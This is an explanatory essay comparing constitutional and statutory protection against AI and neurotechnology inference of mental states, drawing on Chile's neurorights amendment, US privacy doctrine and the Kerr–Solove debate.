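# Should protection against AI inference of mental states be written into constitutions or left to ordinary law?

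## What is being protected, and where legal protection can sit

Mental-state inference is the use of a technical system to estimate an identifiable person's feelings, thoughts, intentions or psychological traits. Examples include recruitment software that scores applicants for confidence and a brain scanner that identifies which of two tasks a volunteer has in mind. Since 2017 lawyers, philosophers and neuroscientists have debated how the law should limit the practice. Some want to write protection into national constitutions, as Chile did for brain activity in 2021. Others prefer ordinary legislation, which the EU and several US states use, because a parliament can rewrite a statute when the technology changes. Both camps mostly aim to protect mental privacy, a person's interest in others not learning their mental states without permission.

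### How a system estimates a mental state

Evidence about mental states can come from text and behaviour, from voice and face, or from the brain. Text and behaviour include what people write, buy and search for, and how they move and type. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering, Arcas and colleagues, 2017) cites research based on everyday activity. One study found that typing patterns on personal devices could allow earlier diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, and another linked the movements of people carrying smartphones to early cognitive impairment. Systems that work from voice and face measure features such as pitch, pauses or facial muscle movements, and match them to labels like "angry" or "bored".

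Recording brain signals requires special equipment. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes, usually through electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow as an indirect marker of brain activity. Ienca and Andorno, in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, describe an experiment in which volunteers privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers and held the choice in mind for a few seconds. The researchers could infer the choice from brain activity during that pause with better-than-chance accuracy.

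The procedure is much the same whatever the evidence. Developers collect recordings from people whose mental state they think they know because the people reported it, carried out an assigned task, or had their recordings labelled by human raters. A model learns which patterns go with which label, then gives each new person a score that measures how closely they resemble the earlier people. The same is true of brain scanning. Ienca and Andorno concede that imaging cannot really read thoughts and only shows differences in activation from which an analyst draws conclusions.

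A score of this kind can be informative about a group but a poor guide to any one member. Ienca and Andorno discuss a study in which researchers scanned the brains of 96 male prisoners around the time of their release, while the men made quick decisions on a computer. Over the next four years, men with low activity in a region associated with decision-making had more than double the risk of reoffending. Ienca and Andorno doubt that a court could use that finding against any particular man without much more work.

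When a mental state is rare, even software with a high accuracy rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a program detects 90% of employees who intend to resign and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a firm of 1,000 people, 50 of whom intend to resign, it would flag 45 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, although the vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy.

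The 95 loyal employees may lose a promotion over an intention they never had. The 45 who were flagged correctly also have a complaint, because they had told nobody of their intention and now their manager knows. Better accuracy helps the people a system misjudges but makes things worse for those it judges correctly. A duty to test for accuracy therefore does nothing for the 45, while a ban or a consent requirement covers everyone. It is also unclear whether a false estimate invades mental privacy at all, since nobody has learned anything true. The wrongly flagged employee's grievance looks more like defamation or unfair treatment.

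Legislators have to decide which step in this process should trigger a rule. A source-based rule depends on where the data came from. The main example is laws on neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring nervous system activity. An inference-based rule applies whenever a system attributes a mental state to a person, whatever data it used. A use-based rule depends on what somebody does with the result, such as using it to make hiring decisions or refuse insurance.

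Ienca and Andorno defend special treatment for the brain. They argue that interrogation and the polygraph reach the mind only through proxies such as speech, behaviour, pulse and skin conductivity, and with low accuracy, whereas neurotechnology accesses the neural process itself. Their point about directness still holds, but their point about accuracy concerned older techniques and does not settle what a current language model can infer from several years of someone's messages. In practice, the direct and indirect routes are also combined. Kellmeyer, in *‘Neurorights’*, expects systems that combine physiological, behavioural and biographical data to become adept at inferring mental states. A rule about brain data alone would govern only one of the inputs to such a system.

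### The places a rule can sit

*Minding Rights*, a 2023 survey of the field by Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, notes that legal protection of the mind could come from international human rights law, domestic constitutions, ordinary domestic law, or some combination. The other options are regulations and non-binding recommendations.

| Instrument | Who makes and changes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
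| Constitution | Usually a special majority, sometimes with a referendum or the consent of regions | Usually prevails over ordinary law |
| Ordinary statute | A normal majority of the legislature | Binds whomever the text covers until the legislature amends or repeals it |
| Regulation | A ministry or agency, under powers that a statute grants | Binds like a statute, but only within those powers |
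| Treaty | The states that negotiate and ratify it | Binds those states; its effect in national courts varies |
| Non-binding recommendation | An international organisation or expert body | None directly, though later laws may copy it |

The EU complicates this scheme. Its legislature passes regulations, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, that apply directly in every member state and prevail over conflicting national law. A national parliament cannot repeal a regulation alone, so from inside one country it is hard to change, somewhat like a constitutional rule, although the EU can amend it by its ordinary legislative procedure.

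Treaties often have limited force within a country because, as Ligthart and colleagues point out, many countries' courts generally do not apply international law unless parliament has legislated to give it effect. Recommendations and declarations can have more influence than their formal status suggests. The 1997 Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights recognised a right not to know one's own genetic information. It was not a treaty, but Ienca and Andorno report that other international and national rules now recognise the same right, and they treat genetics as the precedent for legal protection of the brain.

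Constitutional and international rights also tend to be abstract because they have to cover many different situations, and legislatures and courts must make them specific before anyone can apply them. A clause protecting mental privacy would not settle whether a call centre may run emotion-detection software on its staff. Someone would still have to write that rule, or a judge would have to derive it from the clause.

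### What entrenchment adds

Entrenchment means placing a rule where an ordinary legislative majority cannot change it, usually in a constitution. Entrenched rules generally also take priority over ordinary law. For example, the founding provisions of the *South African Constitution of 1996*, reproduced by South African History Online, make any law or conduct inconsistent with the constitution invalid. Where courts can review legislation, a person can ask a judge to set aside a statute that breaks an entrenched rule.

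Suppose a parliament has banned compulsory brain scans of suspects by ordinary statute, and after a terrorist attack a new majority passes a law allowing them. The newer statute replaces the older one. If the constitution had protected suspects from such scans, a suspect could challenge the new law, and the government would have to either persuade a court that the right permits an exception or amend the constitution.

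How much harder that procedure is depends on the country, and the United States is near the difficult end. An ordinary federal bill needs a simple majority in each chamber, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Legislative Process* puts at 218 of 435 representatives and 51 of 100 senators. A constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both, or 290 representatives and 67 senators in the count that Annenberg Classroom's *Article V* gives, and then the approval of 38 of the 50 states. Thirteen states can therefore stop an amendment that every member of Congress supports. (Strictly, the two-thirds is of members present, as the Constitution Annotated's *Article V* (2022) explains, so the numbers in Congress can be a little lower.)

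The gap is smaller in the Senate than these figures suggest. Senators usually need a three-fifths majority to end debate before a final vote on a bill, according to *The Legislative Process* (2018), a guide from the National Council of State Housing Agencies. A contested statute therefore needs about 60 votes there, compared with 67 for a constitutional amendment. Most of the extra difficulty of amending the Constitution comes from the House and, above all, the states.

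Congress has sent 33 amendments to the states, which have ratified 27, ten of them together as the Bill of Rights. Members have introduced more than 12,000 resolutions proposing amendments, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining Proposed Constitutional Amendments*, testimony to a House committee in 2023. Fewer than three in a thousand reached the states. That ratio somewhat overstates the difficulty of amending the Constitution, since resolutions are easy to introduce and many had no serious prospect.

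James Madison, who drafted much of the US Constitution's amendment rule, defended it in 1788 as a middle course. He argued that too easy a procedure would make the constitution unstable, and too hard a one "might perpetuate its discovered faults". Reversing the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks, took another amendment, the Twenty-First, which again needed two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Writing a definition of neural data into a constitution carries the same risk, because a drafting mistake would be as hard to remove as the protection itself.

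### Whom a constitutional right binds

Constitutional rights mainly restrain governments, but many of those who infer mental states are private parties, such as employers, app makers and advertising platforms. When a constitutional right binds private parties as well as the state, lawyers say it has horizontal effect.

South Africa's Bill of Rights can bind companies. Under section 8(2) of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online edition), a right binds "a natural or a juristic person", which includes a company, to the extent that it is applicable, given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. Where legislation does not give effect to the right, section 8(3) requires courts to apply the common law or, if necessary, develop it. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Vertical and horizontal application* explains that rights can bind companies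 because large companies can have great power over people. Because a right applies only "to the extent that" it is applicable, judges must still decide case by case whether it binds a given company.

In the United States, constitutional rights mostly restrict only the government. *State Action Doctrine*, an academic article on this rule, recognises only one exception, the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery by private parties as well as by the government. The article defends the rule on the grounds that a constitution exists to create and limit a government, which can then control private parties through statutes.

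American courts hold firmly to this, as a dispute over New York cable television shows. MNN, a private corporation that ran the city's public access channels, suspended two people who said they had criticised it in a film. They sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the amendment constrains only government actors, so the pair had to show that MNN had become one. The Supreme Court treats a private party as a government actor when the government compels its conduct, when the two act jointly, or when the private party performs a function that traditionally belonged to government alone. In 2019 the Court ruled for MNN by five votes to four.

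An American amendment on mental privacy in the usual form would therefore restrain the police and state schools but not a private recruitment platform. Drafters could instead follow the Thirteenth Amendment and prohibit the practice outright, or Congress could regulate companies by statute, without a constitutional amendment. Other countries fall between the American and South African models. In Germany, for instance, constitutional values shape how courts interpret private law.

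### How the debate began

Two 2017 articles framed the debate. In April, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued that existing human rights might not be enough to deal with neurotechnology, and proposed four more. Cognitive liberty, in the version they adopted, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects brain information recorded by a device and the neural activity that produces it. Mental integrity prohibits interventions that directly access and manipulate neural signalling without the person's informed consent and cause physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects personal identity from being altered by others without the person's consent.

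Ienca and Andorno expected the objection of "rights inflation", that each new right devalues the rest. They answered with a test from the international lawyer Philip Alston, under which a new human right must reflect a fundamental value, add something to existing law, be capable of wide international consensus, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. They think all four of their proposed rights pass. Mental integrity is arguably the most precise, because its conditions are explicit. Wide international consensus was only a forecast when they wrote.

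Ienca and Andorno did not claim that mental privacy should be absolute. They saw good initial reasons to allow a compulsory brain scan, under warrant, of someone the police reasonably suspect of a serious crime. They left open whether the result would amount to forced self-incrimination, which many legal systems forbid. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe had earlier written that "the skull should be designated as a domain of absolute privacy", closed even to a court order.

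The second article, by Yuste, Goering and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in November. It came out of a workshop at Columbia University that May, where neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers, some of them from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel, had met as the Morningside Group. The group's four concerns were privacy and consent, agency and identity, the augmentation of human abilities, and bias. They wanted neural data to stay private unless the person explicitly opted in to sharing it, and they wanted its sale strictly regulated, perhaps along the lines of the American ban on selling organs. They also warned that individual consent would not fully protect privacy, because enough neural data from people who agreed to share, combined with large amounts of ordinary data, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who had refused.

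Yuste and colleagues recommended adding "neurorights" to international treaties. Because they considered international declarations weak, they also called for a new convention on prohibited uses of neurotechnology and machine intelligence, with a United Nations working group to review compliance. They left it to each government to translate the guidelines into specific laws. Ienca and Andorno had also made their case in terms of human rights law. Whether to put such rights in national constitutions became a pressing question only when Chile's legislators took up the idea.

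There are now four competing positions. Supporters of a new constitutional right argue that older rights predate the technology and that only an entrenched clause will protect people when governments or companies find inference useful. Supporters of ordinary statutes reply that detailed rules can bind companies directly and that legislatures can revise those rules as the technology changes. Other scholars want courts to interpret existing rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, broadly enough to cover the mind. The fourth position is a compromise in which the constitution states a short principle and statutes set the definitions, exceptions and penalties.

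## The case for a new constitutional right

Chile's constitutional clause began with a talk in January 2018 at the Congreso Futuro, a science event that the Chilean Senate sponsors. The speaker was Rafael Yuste, the Columbia University neuroscientist who was first author of the *Nature* article. A year later he met Senator Guido Girardi to explore a pilot constitutional amendment. Both dates come from *Neurorights in Chile*, a timeline by the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group that Yuste co-founded.

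Girardi and four colleagues from left and right introduced the amendment in October 2020. The Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), a record of how the law passed, includes their motion and the debates on it. Girardi told the Senate that Yuste's group of 25 neuroscientists had written almost all of the text with Chile's Catholic University, so the scientists and the senators largely make the same arguments.

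### The five proposed rights

The motion lists five new human rights and credits them to Yuste's group. The definitions here come from *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), by Yuste, the human rights lawyer Jared Genser and Stephanie Herrmann, then a law student.

| Right | What it would protect | Does it concern inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | The ability to keep thoughts from disclosure | Yes, directly |
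| Identity | Control over one's physical and mental integrity | Hardly; it concerns altering a person |
| Agency | Freedom of thought and the free will to choose one's actions | Indirectly, where knowing someone's thoughts helps others to steer them |
| Fair access to mental augmentation | A just distribution of technology that improves the senses or the mind | No |
| Protection from algorithmic bias | Technology free of built-in prejudice | Partly, where a biased system misjudges a mental state |

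As an example of bias, Yuste, Genser and Herrmann imagine a hiring algorithm that discriminates against an applicant because it has misread her brain data. Only a right to mental privacy would also help an applicant whose data the algorithm had read correctly.

*The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) describes the right to mental privacy as a right against others deciphering one's neural activity without consent. This is narrower than the name suggests, because it covers only inferences from neural activity. A recruiter who drew the same conclusions from an applicant's emails would not violate it. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who also wants new rights, told Spichak that she prefers a broader "cognitive liberty", which would cover technologies that predict mental states without measuring the brain.

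The Chilean sponsors knew that brain signals were only part of the problem. Girardi told the Senate that platforms such as Facebook and Google already used people's data to predict and change their behaviour, and he called neurotechnology "the last frontier" because it reads the brain directly. He told the committee that separate rules for platforms were being prepared. In January 2021 he proposed a stronger text, which would have added the "inviolability" of the brain to the right to life and allowed access to neural activity only if a law provided for it and the person consented. The committee merged this with two other amendments into a shorter principle, which requires the legislature to safeguard brain activity and the information that comes from it.

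### A private mind as the basis of other freedoms

Voting, worshipping, signing a contract and bearing responsibility for a crime all assume that people make up their own minds. In their motion, the senators argued that law itself rests on this assumption, and that a technology able to make people act without their will would remove it. Ennio Vivaldi, then rector of the University of Chile, connected this argument to privacy, telling the committee that the brain is the only place where people can keep their thoughts and decide whether to disclose them. On this view, the constitution should protect the private mind at least as strongly as it protects the freedoms that depend on it.

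The argument for a new right is hard to extend from altering minds to reading them, because its most striking examples concern alteration. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann describe experiments in which scientists recorded a mouse's brain while it ate, then stimulated the same parts and made it eat again. Ciro Colombara, a lawyer who advised the senators, said that reading someone's thoughts invades their privacy, while causing them to think or want something destroys their free will. An employer who estimates that an applicant is anxious has learned something about the applicant without controlling them.

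Senator Jaime Quintana's argument for a new right applies to inference itself. He said a dictatorship could fit people with biometric bracelets and find out what they thought of the regime. Citizens who expected it to notice dissent would have reason to avoid even reading about the opposition, so the regime would not have to change anyone's opinions. Quintana exaggerated when he said this was already perfectly possible in 2020, but people will censor themselves if they believe a bad score from the bracelet leads to punishment, even when the score is often wrong.

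Senator Francisco Huenchumilla, who voted for the amendment, objected that Chile's constitution already protected psychological integrity and that courts in the United States and Colombia adapt old provisions to new times. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann answer this kind of objection by arguing that existing human rights are written in very generic terms. They point to Article 17 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. They are right that the UN's official commentary on the article, published in 1988, does not discuss the privacy of thought, but wrong that it does not mention technology, since it requires laws to regulate personal information held on computers and in data banks. Scholars who prefer to reinterpret existing rights would leave courts to fill the gap on privacy of thought.

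### Balanced privacy and absolute freedom of thought

A court can weigh privacy against other interests, which is why the police may search a house with a warrant. Lawyers call such a right relative. An absolute right, like the right not to suffer torture, allows no weighing. Muñoz (2024), in *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, argues from this difference that protecting the mind through privacy law alone is a mistake. José M. Muñoz, a specialist in neurotechnology and law, had prepared an expert submission for the Chilean Supreme Court's 2023 case on neural data. The argument runs as follows:

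1. Privacy is a relative right, so collective interests can override it.
2. Analysis of brain data could reveal a person's political views, religious beliefs or values.
3. No collective interest could justify extracting these from anyone.
4. Therefore privacy protects them too weakly, and the law needs an absolute right to freedom of thought that covers them.

Muñoz gives the example of a bus driver who wears an EEG headset. Monitoring the driver for fatigue may be justified because passengers could die if the driver falls asleep, but examining the driver's brain data for political or religious views could never be justified.

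Both inferences might come from a single recording. Muñoz compares raw brain data to crude oil, which becomes more valuable with refining. A bus company that kept its recordings could run a new analysis on them years later. Keeping such data on the device, as Farahany suggests, would help. The headset could calculate a fatigue score, warn the driver and discard the signal.

The example also counts against a source-based rule, which would treat the two uses alike because both start from neural data. The two uses differ in the mental state being inferred. The driver's social media posts are probably a better guide to their politics than an EEG headset, and if no interest could justify inferring the driver's politics from brain signals, it is hard to see what would justify inferring them from posts. Muñoz writes only about neurotechnology, but the reasoning applies to any kind of data.

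The main objection is that fatigue and political opinion are the easy cases. Suppose the headset could detect that the driver intends to crash the bus. Unlike tiredness, an intention is a thought, but the passengers have a very strong interest in knowing about it. If the absolute right covers intentions, it forbids an inference that most people would want the company to make, and if it doesn't, someone has to decide which thoughts it protects.

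Abel Wajnerman, a philosopher of neuroscience, told the Chilean committee that some ethicists would permit non-invasive brain reading under a court order, while others regard the result as testimony protected by the right against self-incrimination. He urged the senators to say whether mental privacy was absolute or relative. The clause they adopted leaves the conditions to the legislature.

Muñoz wants the absolute right to exist alongside other regulation, so it could protect a small core (politics, religion, values) while courts balance interests in other cases. This would let the law treat a driver's fatigue differently from the driver's politics, but it does not settle how to treat intentions. Supporters of new rights disagree on this point. Ienca and Andorno, for example, were willing to allow compulsory scans of suspects under warrant.

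The core of the right would also probably not be new. Article 18 of the UN covenant allows states to limit how people manifest a religion or belief but allows no limit on thought itself, although Muñoz says that existing declarations protect only the outward expression of thought. The article does not state, however, that inferring a thought violates the right.

### Tying the hands of later majorities

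The arguments so far explain why a rule should be strong, which a statute could also be. Entrenchment needs a further reason, and the best available is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance against a choice one expects to regret. The political theorist Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. The Chilean sponsors did not use the term, but their speeches contain most of the argument:

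1. Governments and large companies gain most from knowing what people think, and they have more influence over legislation than the people they observe.
2. Sooner or later a majority in parliament will want to permit more inference, perhaps after a terrorist attack or because an industry promises jobs.
3. People can foresee this now, while the pressure is still low.
4. Therefore they should put the limit where such a majority cannot remove it.

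Senator Rabindranath Quinteros doubted that large companies would restrain themselves if it meant losing large profits. Quintana named Google and the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent as companies that might dislike the amendment. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann report that investors put more than $19 billion into over 200 neurotechnology companies in twenty years. They also cite footage from Chinese primary schools where pupils had to wear headsets that recorded their concentration, and teachers passed the results to parents without asking the children.

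Chile protects its clause in two ways. When Congress adopted the clause, changing this chapter of the constitution took two-thirds of the deputies and senators in office, or 29 senators; 37 voted for the amendment in its first Senate vote. In August 2022 Congress lowered the threshold to four-sevenths, so the clause became easier to remove less than a year after it took effect. The second protection limits ordinary laws, which may regulate a constitutional right but may never affect its "essential content", according to the sponsors' explanation reproduced by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile. On that reading, a simple majority could set conditions for monitoring bus drivers but could not remove the core of the right.

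Elster himself later raised the best-known objection in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he accepted that people who write constitutions usually bind others rather than themselves. Unlike Ulysses, the senators of 2021 were binding other people, including the voters of 2050. The sponsors answered that they had left later generations plenty of room. The motion describes the right as open-textured, with its details for legislators and judges to work out. But that flexibility also weakens the commitment the clause makes.

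Putting the clause in Chile's constitution did not make it very secure at the time, because Chileans had voted in October 2020 to replace that constitution. A senator reminded colleagues during the debate that a new one was coming. The clause survived only because voters rejected both replacement drafts, in 2022 and 2023.

Companies may not need a change in the law to get users' data if users agree to hand it over. Spichak reports that the Neurorights Foundation examined 30 user agreements for consumer neurotechnology and found that 29 gave the company rights that would let it sell the data. Girardi called the consent people give to apps false, because nobody reads the terms and refusing means going without the app. Yuste proposed requiring the kind of consent that doctors need for an organ transplant. Quinteros went further and said that even consent should not validate outside control of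 a person's mind for non-medical purposes.

The transplant standard, however, was in a companion bill, not the constitution. The amendment's first draft mentioned consent but left its requirements to ordinary law, and the adopted version leaves consent out. The precommitment against companies therefore depends on a statute that an ordinary majority can rewrite.

### A remedy before there is a statute

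A detailed statute can take years to pass, and people may suffer harm while they wait. If courts can enforce a constitutional right directly, it starts protecting people the day it takes effect. Senator Carolina Goic, another sponsor, reminded the Senate how hard it had been to pass a law on personal data, which ought to have been simpler.

The sponsors placed their clause next to the right to life, in the first paragraph of Article 19, partly so that people could go to court quickly. Article 20 lets anyone who suffers arbitrary or illegal interference with certain rights, including those in that paragraph, petition an appeals court. Girardi later filed such a petition himself, and in August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete the brain data it had collected from him. The Neurorights Foundation describes the ruling as upholding neurorights.

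The Chilean lawyers Danielle Zaror, of the University of Chile, and Pablo Contreras, of the Central University of Chile, argue that the clause was irrelevant to the case, which data protection law already covered. Zaror also objects to the premise that Chileans had no protection before the clause. J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who runs the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, told Spichak of concerns that the clause had confused the work of health authorities and the application of data protection law.

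Responding to critics in general, Yuste called some of their objections "poorly informed" and insisted that neither existing rights nor privacy legislation is adequate. He added that some critics may receive industry money, although the experts Spichak interviewed said they had taken none from neurotechnology companies. The critics' funding would not affect the legal point. If older law was enough to decide the case, the ruling is weak evidence that a new clause provides a remedy.

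Colombara, who supported the amendment, told the senators that a constitutional rule would not be enough and that judges and citizens needed statutory definitions. A right to sue also helps only people who know what was done to them. Girardi knew that Emotiv held his data, but a job applicant whom software has scored for confidence may never find out. A short constitutional principle is unlikely, by itself, to make the employer disclose the scoring.

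The advantage also depends on national procedure, and is greatest where a person can take a constitutional complaint against a company straight to court, as in Chile.

### Acting before the industry grows

Girardi argued most often about timing. He told the committee that a technology is difficult to limit once companies have industrialised it, and recalled that Chile's digital television law was obsolete by the time Congress had finished it. A rule adopted early meets little resistance because few investors or users stand to lose from it. Yuste told the committee that no worrying neurotechnology product was yet on sale but that companies were developing some. He said they would have to design their devices to comply if they wanted to sell them in Chile.

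Other supporters also argue for acting early. Sciena's *We must expand human rights to cover neurotechnology* calls for "anticipatory governance" before harmful misuse reaches the public. The Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights*, which accompanies an interview with Yuste and Genser, includes the advice to start thinking hard now, not in 10 or 20 years.

Acting early means acting on forecasts, and some of the forecasts were poor. Lara Gálvez complains that the risks remain speculative and that the most visible supporters make highly exaggerated claims. The Senate record supports his complaint. In December 2020 Girardi said that neurotechnology could already read the unconscious, and that Elon Musk's company Neuralink had built an interface that transmitted thoughts from one brain to another. But according to the sponsors' own motion, the device Neuralink had shown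 that August recorded the neural activity of a pig as it ran around its pen.

Early drafting can also lock in a definition before anyone knows what it should cover. Pedro Maldonado, a neuroscientist at the University of Chile, noticed that the companion bill defined neural data by the activity patterns of neurons. He warned that data from techniques that measure other signs of brain activity, such as blood flow, might not be covered. If the constitution had contained the same definition, correcting it would have taken another amendment.

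The sponsors and their advisers responded by keeping the constitutional text broad. Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, praised the text for not being tied to a particular technology and warned that adding the word "mental" might lead judges to read it as a rule about neurorights alone. Broad wording stays useful longer as technology changes, but it gives judges less to apply, which weakens the claim that a constitutional clause provides an immediate remedy.

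A legislature can also pass a statute early, so timing alone does not favour a constitutional right. Supporters can point to Chile, where the amendment went from motion to presidential signature in just over a year with almost no opposition, perhaps because senators find it easier to agree on a principle than on definitions, exceptions and fines. In the United States, however, a statute would almost certainly be quicker than an amendment.

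The argument for acting early may not apply to inference from ordinary data. Girardi told the Senate that it was already almost impossible to control how platforms capture and use personal information, because nobody had regulated them in time. If he was right, a constitutional limit on inferring mental states from messages, purchases or browsing would apply to companies that already depend on the practice. Supporters of the limit could still appeal to precommitment or to the value of a private mind, but they could no longer argue that it would come early.

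## The case for ordinary statutes

Pedro Maldonado worried that Chile's companion bill defined neural data too narrowly to cover scans of blood flow. Legislators can easily correct such a mistake in a statute. People who prefer ordinary legislation expect many more of these mistakes, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a machine might estimate a mental state.

### Fixed words and changing technology

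Suppose a country's constitution banned inferring emotions from recordings of brain activity. An employer could still legally buy and use software that infers emotions from employees' voices. If the ban were an ordinary statute, parliament could extend it to voices by a simple majority. Amending the constitution would take a special majority, and by then the companies selling the software would be lobbying against the change.

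The argument that constitutional rights become obsolete works only if the text names a technology or a type of data. Broad clauses have lasted much longer. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Solove (2005), in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, traces how the Supreme Court applied it to the telephone. In 1928 the Court held that a wiretap was not a search, because the officers had not entered the defendants' homes or offices. In 1967 it overruled that decision, although the amendment's text had not changed. The Court similarly refused to extend freedom of speech to films in 1915, then extended it to films in 1952 and to video games in 2011. Whether a right becomes obsolete seems to depend more on its wording than on its place in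 a constitution.

Broad wording has drawbacks too. Americans waited 39 years for constitutional protection against wiretaps, and film-makers waited 37 years for constitutional protection of their films. Drafters also cannot control how judges will apply a broad clause. In 2011 the Supreme Court relied on the free speech clause, which dates from 1791, to strike down a Vermont privacy law that restricted the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. So supporters of statutes can still object that a narrow clause goes out of date and a broad one leaves the hard decisions to judges.

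Statutes go out of date too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for "doing less", on the grounds that technological forecasts are unreliable and that early legislation has hidden drawbacks, such as biased enforcement and regulators who come to serve the industry they supervise. It recommends that judges adapt general law case by case. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, similarly points out that most new technology needs no new law, since killing someone is murder whatever the weapon. An employer who rejects every applicant whom software scores as depressed may already break a law against disability discrimination, whether the software analysed voices, emails or brain signals. The risk of obsolescence is therefore a reason for general wording as well as easy amendment, and choosing a statute over a constitutional provision guarantees only easier amendment.

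### Rules that need numbers

A constitutional clause can declare the mind inviolable, but rules on how an employee withdraws consent, which agency inspects the software and how large the fine should be belong in ordinary statutes.

Wiretapping shows how much detail a working rule needs. The Fourth Amendment is 54 words long. The Wiretap Act of 1968, as Solove describes it, limits a surveillance order to thirty days, renewable for another thirty. Only senior officials may apply, and they must explain why other investigative methods would not work. The order must also include procedures to limit how much the police record.

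Rules on mental-state inference would also need numerical limits on error, and no single limit would suit every use. Suppose a legislature wants at least half the flags to be right when a program looks for employees who intend to resign. In a firm of 1,000 where 50 people intend to resign, a program that finds 45 of them may wrongly flag at most 45 of the other 950, or about 4.7%. If only 10 intend to resign and the program finds nine, it may wrongly flag at most nine of the other 990, or about 0.9%. A statute can require vendors to report how often their flags are wrong and let a regulator set the limit for each use. A constitutional clause that fixed one percentage would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

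Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, argues in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that there are already plenty of abstract principles. He wants lawyers and scientists to work out who may obtain neural data, for which purposes, and who may override a person's mental privacy and why. Existing law may need only a small change. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already prohibits processing genetic and health data, apart from listed exceptions, and much brain data counts as health data. If some does not, Bublitz suggests adding "neurodata" to the protected categories.

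The need for detailed rules is a reason to have a statute, but a country can have both a statute and a constitutional clause. To use that need as an argument against the clause, opponents must show that the clause would add nothing to a good statute or would interfere with it. For example, a court might rely on the clause to strike down an exception for medical research that the legislature had carefully negotiated. Opponents must also assume that the legislature will pass the detailed rules. If it never does, and there is no clause, people have neither detailed rules nor a constitutional principle to rely on in court.

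### Who understands the technology

American scholars of surveillance law have argued for two decades about whether legislators or judges are better at writing rules for new technology. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had written the US Justice Department's manual on computer searches, began the dispute with *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (Kerr 2004). He argued that judges should be cautious while a technology is changing and let legislatures write the main rules for police investigations. He was challenging what he called the popular view, that courts should respond first when technology threatens privacy, with legislatures "a distant second".

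He argues that judges know too little about new technologies and rule on them too late. After several Supreme Court justices struggled to understand pagers, he reposted a passage in *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*. In it, he wrote that judges work from a brief factual record, narrowly argued briefs and a short hearing. That is enough for a case about a traffic stop, but in a case about encryption or data mining, judges fall back on metaphors and cannot tell whether the metaphors are accurate or the facts typical. Courts also rule on past events, one case at a time, whereas a legislature can hear experts, write general rules in advance and revise them. He thought constitutional rules tend to lag behind statutes and current technology by at least a decade.

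Kerr's favourite example is *United States v. Bach*, in which a trial judge, meaning to protect privacy, ruled that a police officer had to be present whenever an internet provider searched its own servers to comply with a warrant. In *Technology, privacy, and the courts*, a reply to critics, Kerr argues that the rule would either have slowed investigations without protecting anyone or forced the police to station officers permanently at internet companies.

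Solove, a privacy scholar, draws the opposite lesson from the case. An appeals court reversed the ruling after Kerr explained the technology in a brief, so the judges did come to understand it. Solove sees no reason to expect the average legislator to understand technology better.

He also disputes that legislatures keep up. By his count, Congress made major changes to electronic surveillance law only five times between 1934 and 2001. Its first law, in 1934, came six years after the Supreme Court refused to treat wiretaps as searches. The FBI interpreted that law as banning only the disclosure of recordings in court, and kept tapping telephones. Devices that record the numbers a person dials were in wide use by the 1960s, but the Supreme Court did not rule on them until 1979, and Congress did not regulate them until 1986. Several of the surveillance statutes also do not exclude illegally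 obtained evidence from trial, so defendants have little reason to complain when the police break those laws. Kerr had criticised that gap too.

According to a footnote in Solove's article, Kerr answered that Solove was comparing real statutes with an idealised Fourth Amendment. Kerr has a point, because the courts had created many of the gaps in the amendment's protection. In 1976 and 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial, since they have given that information to a company. Congress then passed laws protecting both, though less strongly than a warrant requirement would have. But in 2018 the Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been, which a federal statute had let them get on weaker evidence.

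Solove argues that neither courts nor legislatures have a strong advantage as rule-makers, which seems the fairest reading of the American evidence. Kerr's argument favours statutes only if legislators revisit the subject regularly, but Congress often waited until after a scandal or an attack.

The dispute turned to mental states almost immediately. In *A World Without Privacy* (2004), Sherry Colb imagined a "brain wave recorder" that could detect from ten feet away whether someone was anxious, aroused, guilty or aggressive. She argued that, under Kerr's approach, the police could point it at innocent people without engaging their constitutional rights, because the device never touches anyone's property. Kerr replied that his article did not say how the Fourth Amendment should apply to such a device, and that he did not deny courts a role. He added that Congress has ample power to regulate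 almost any technology that crosses state lines. Neither point protects people who are scanned before Congress acts.
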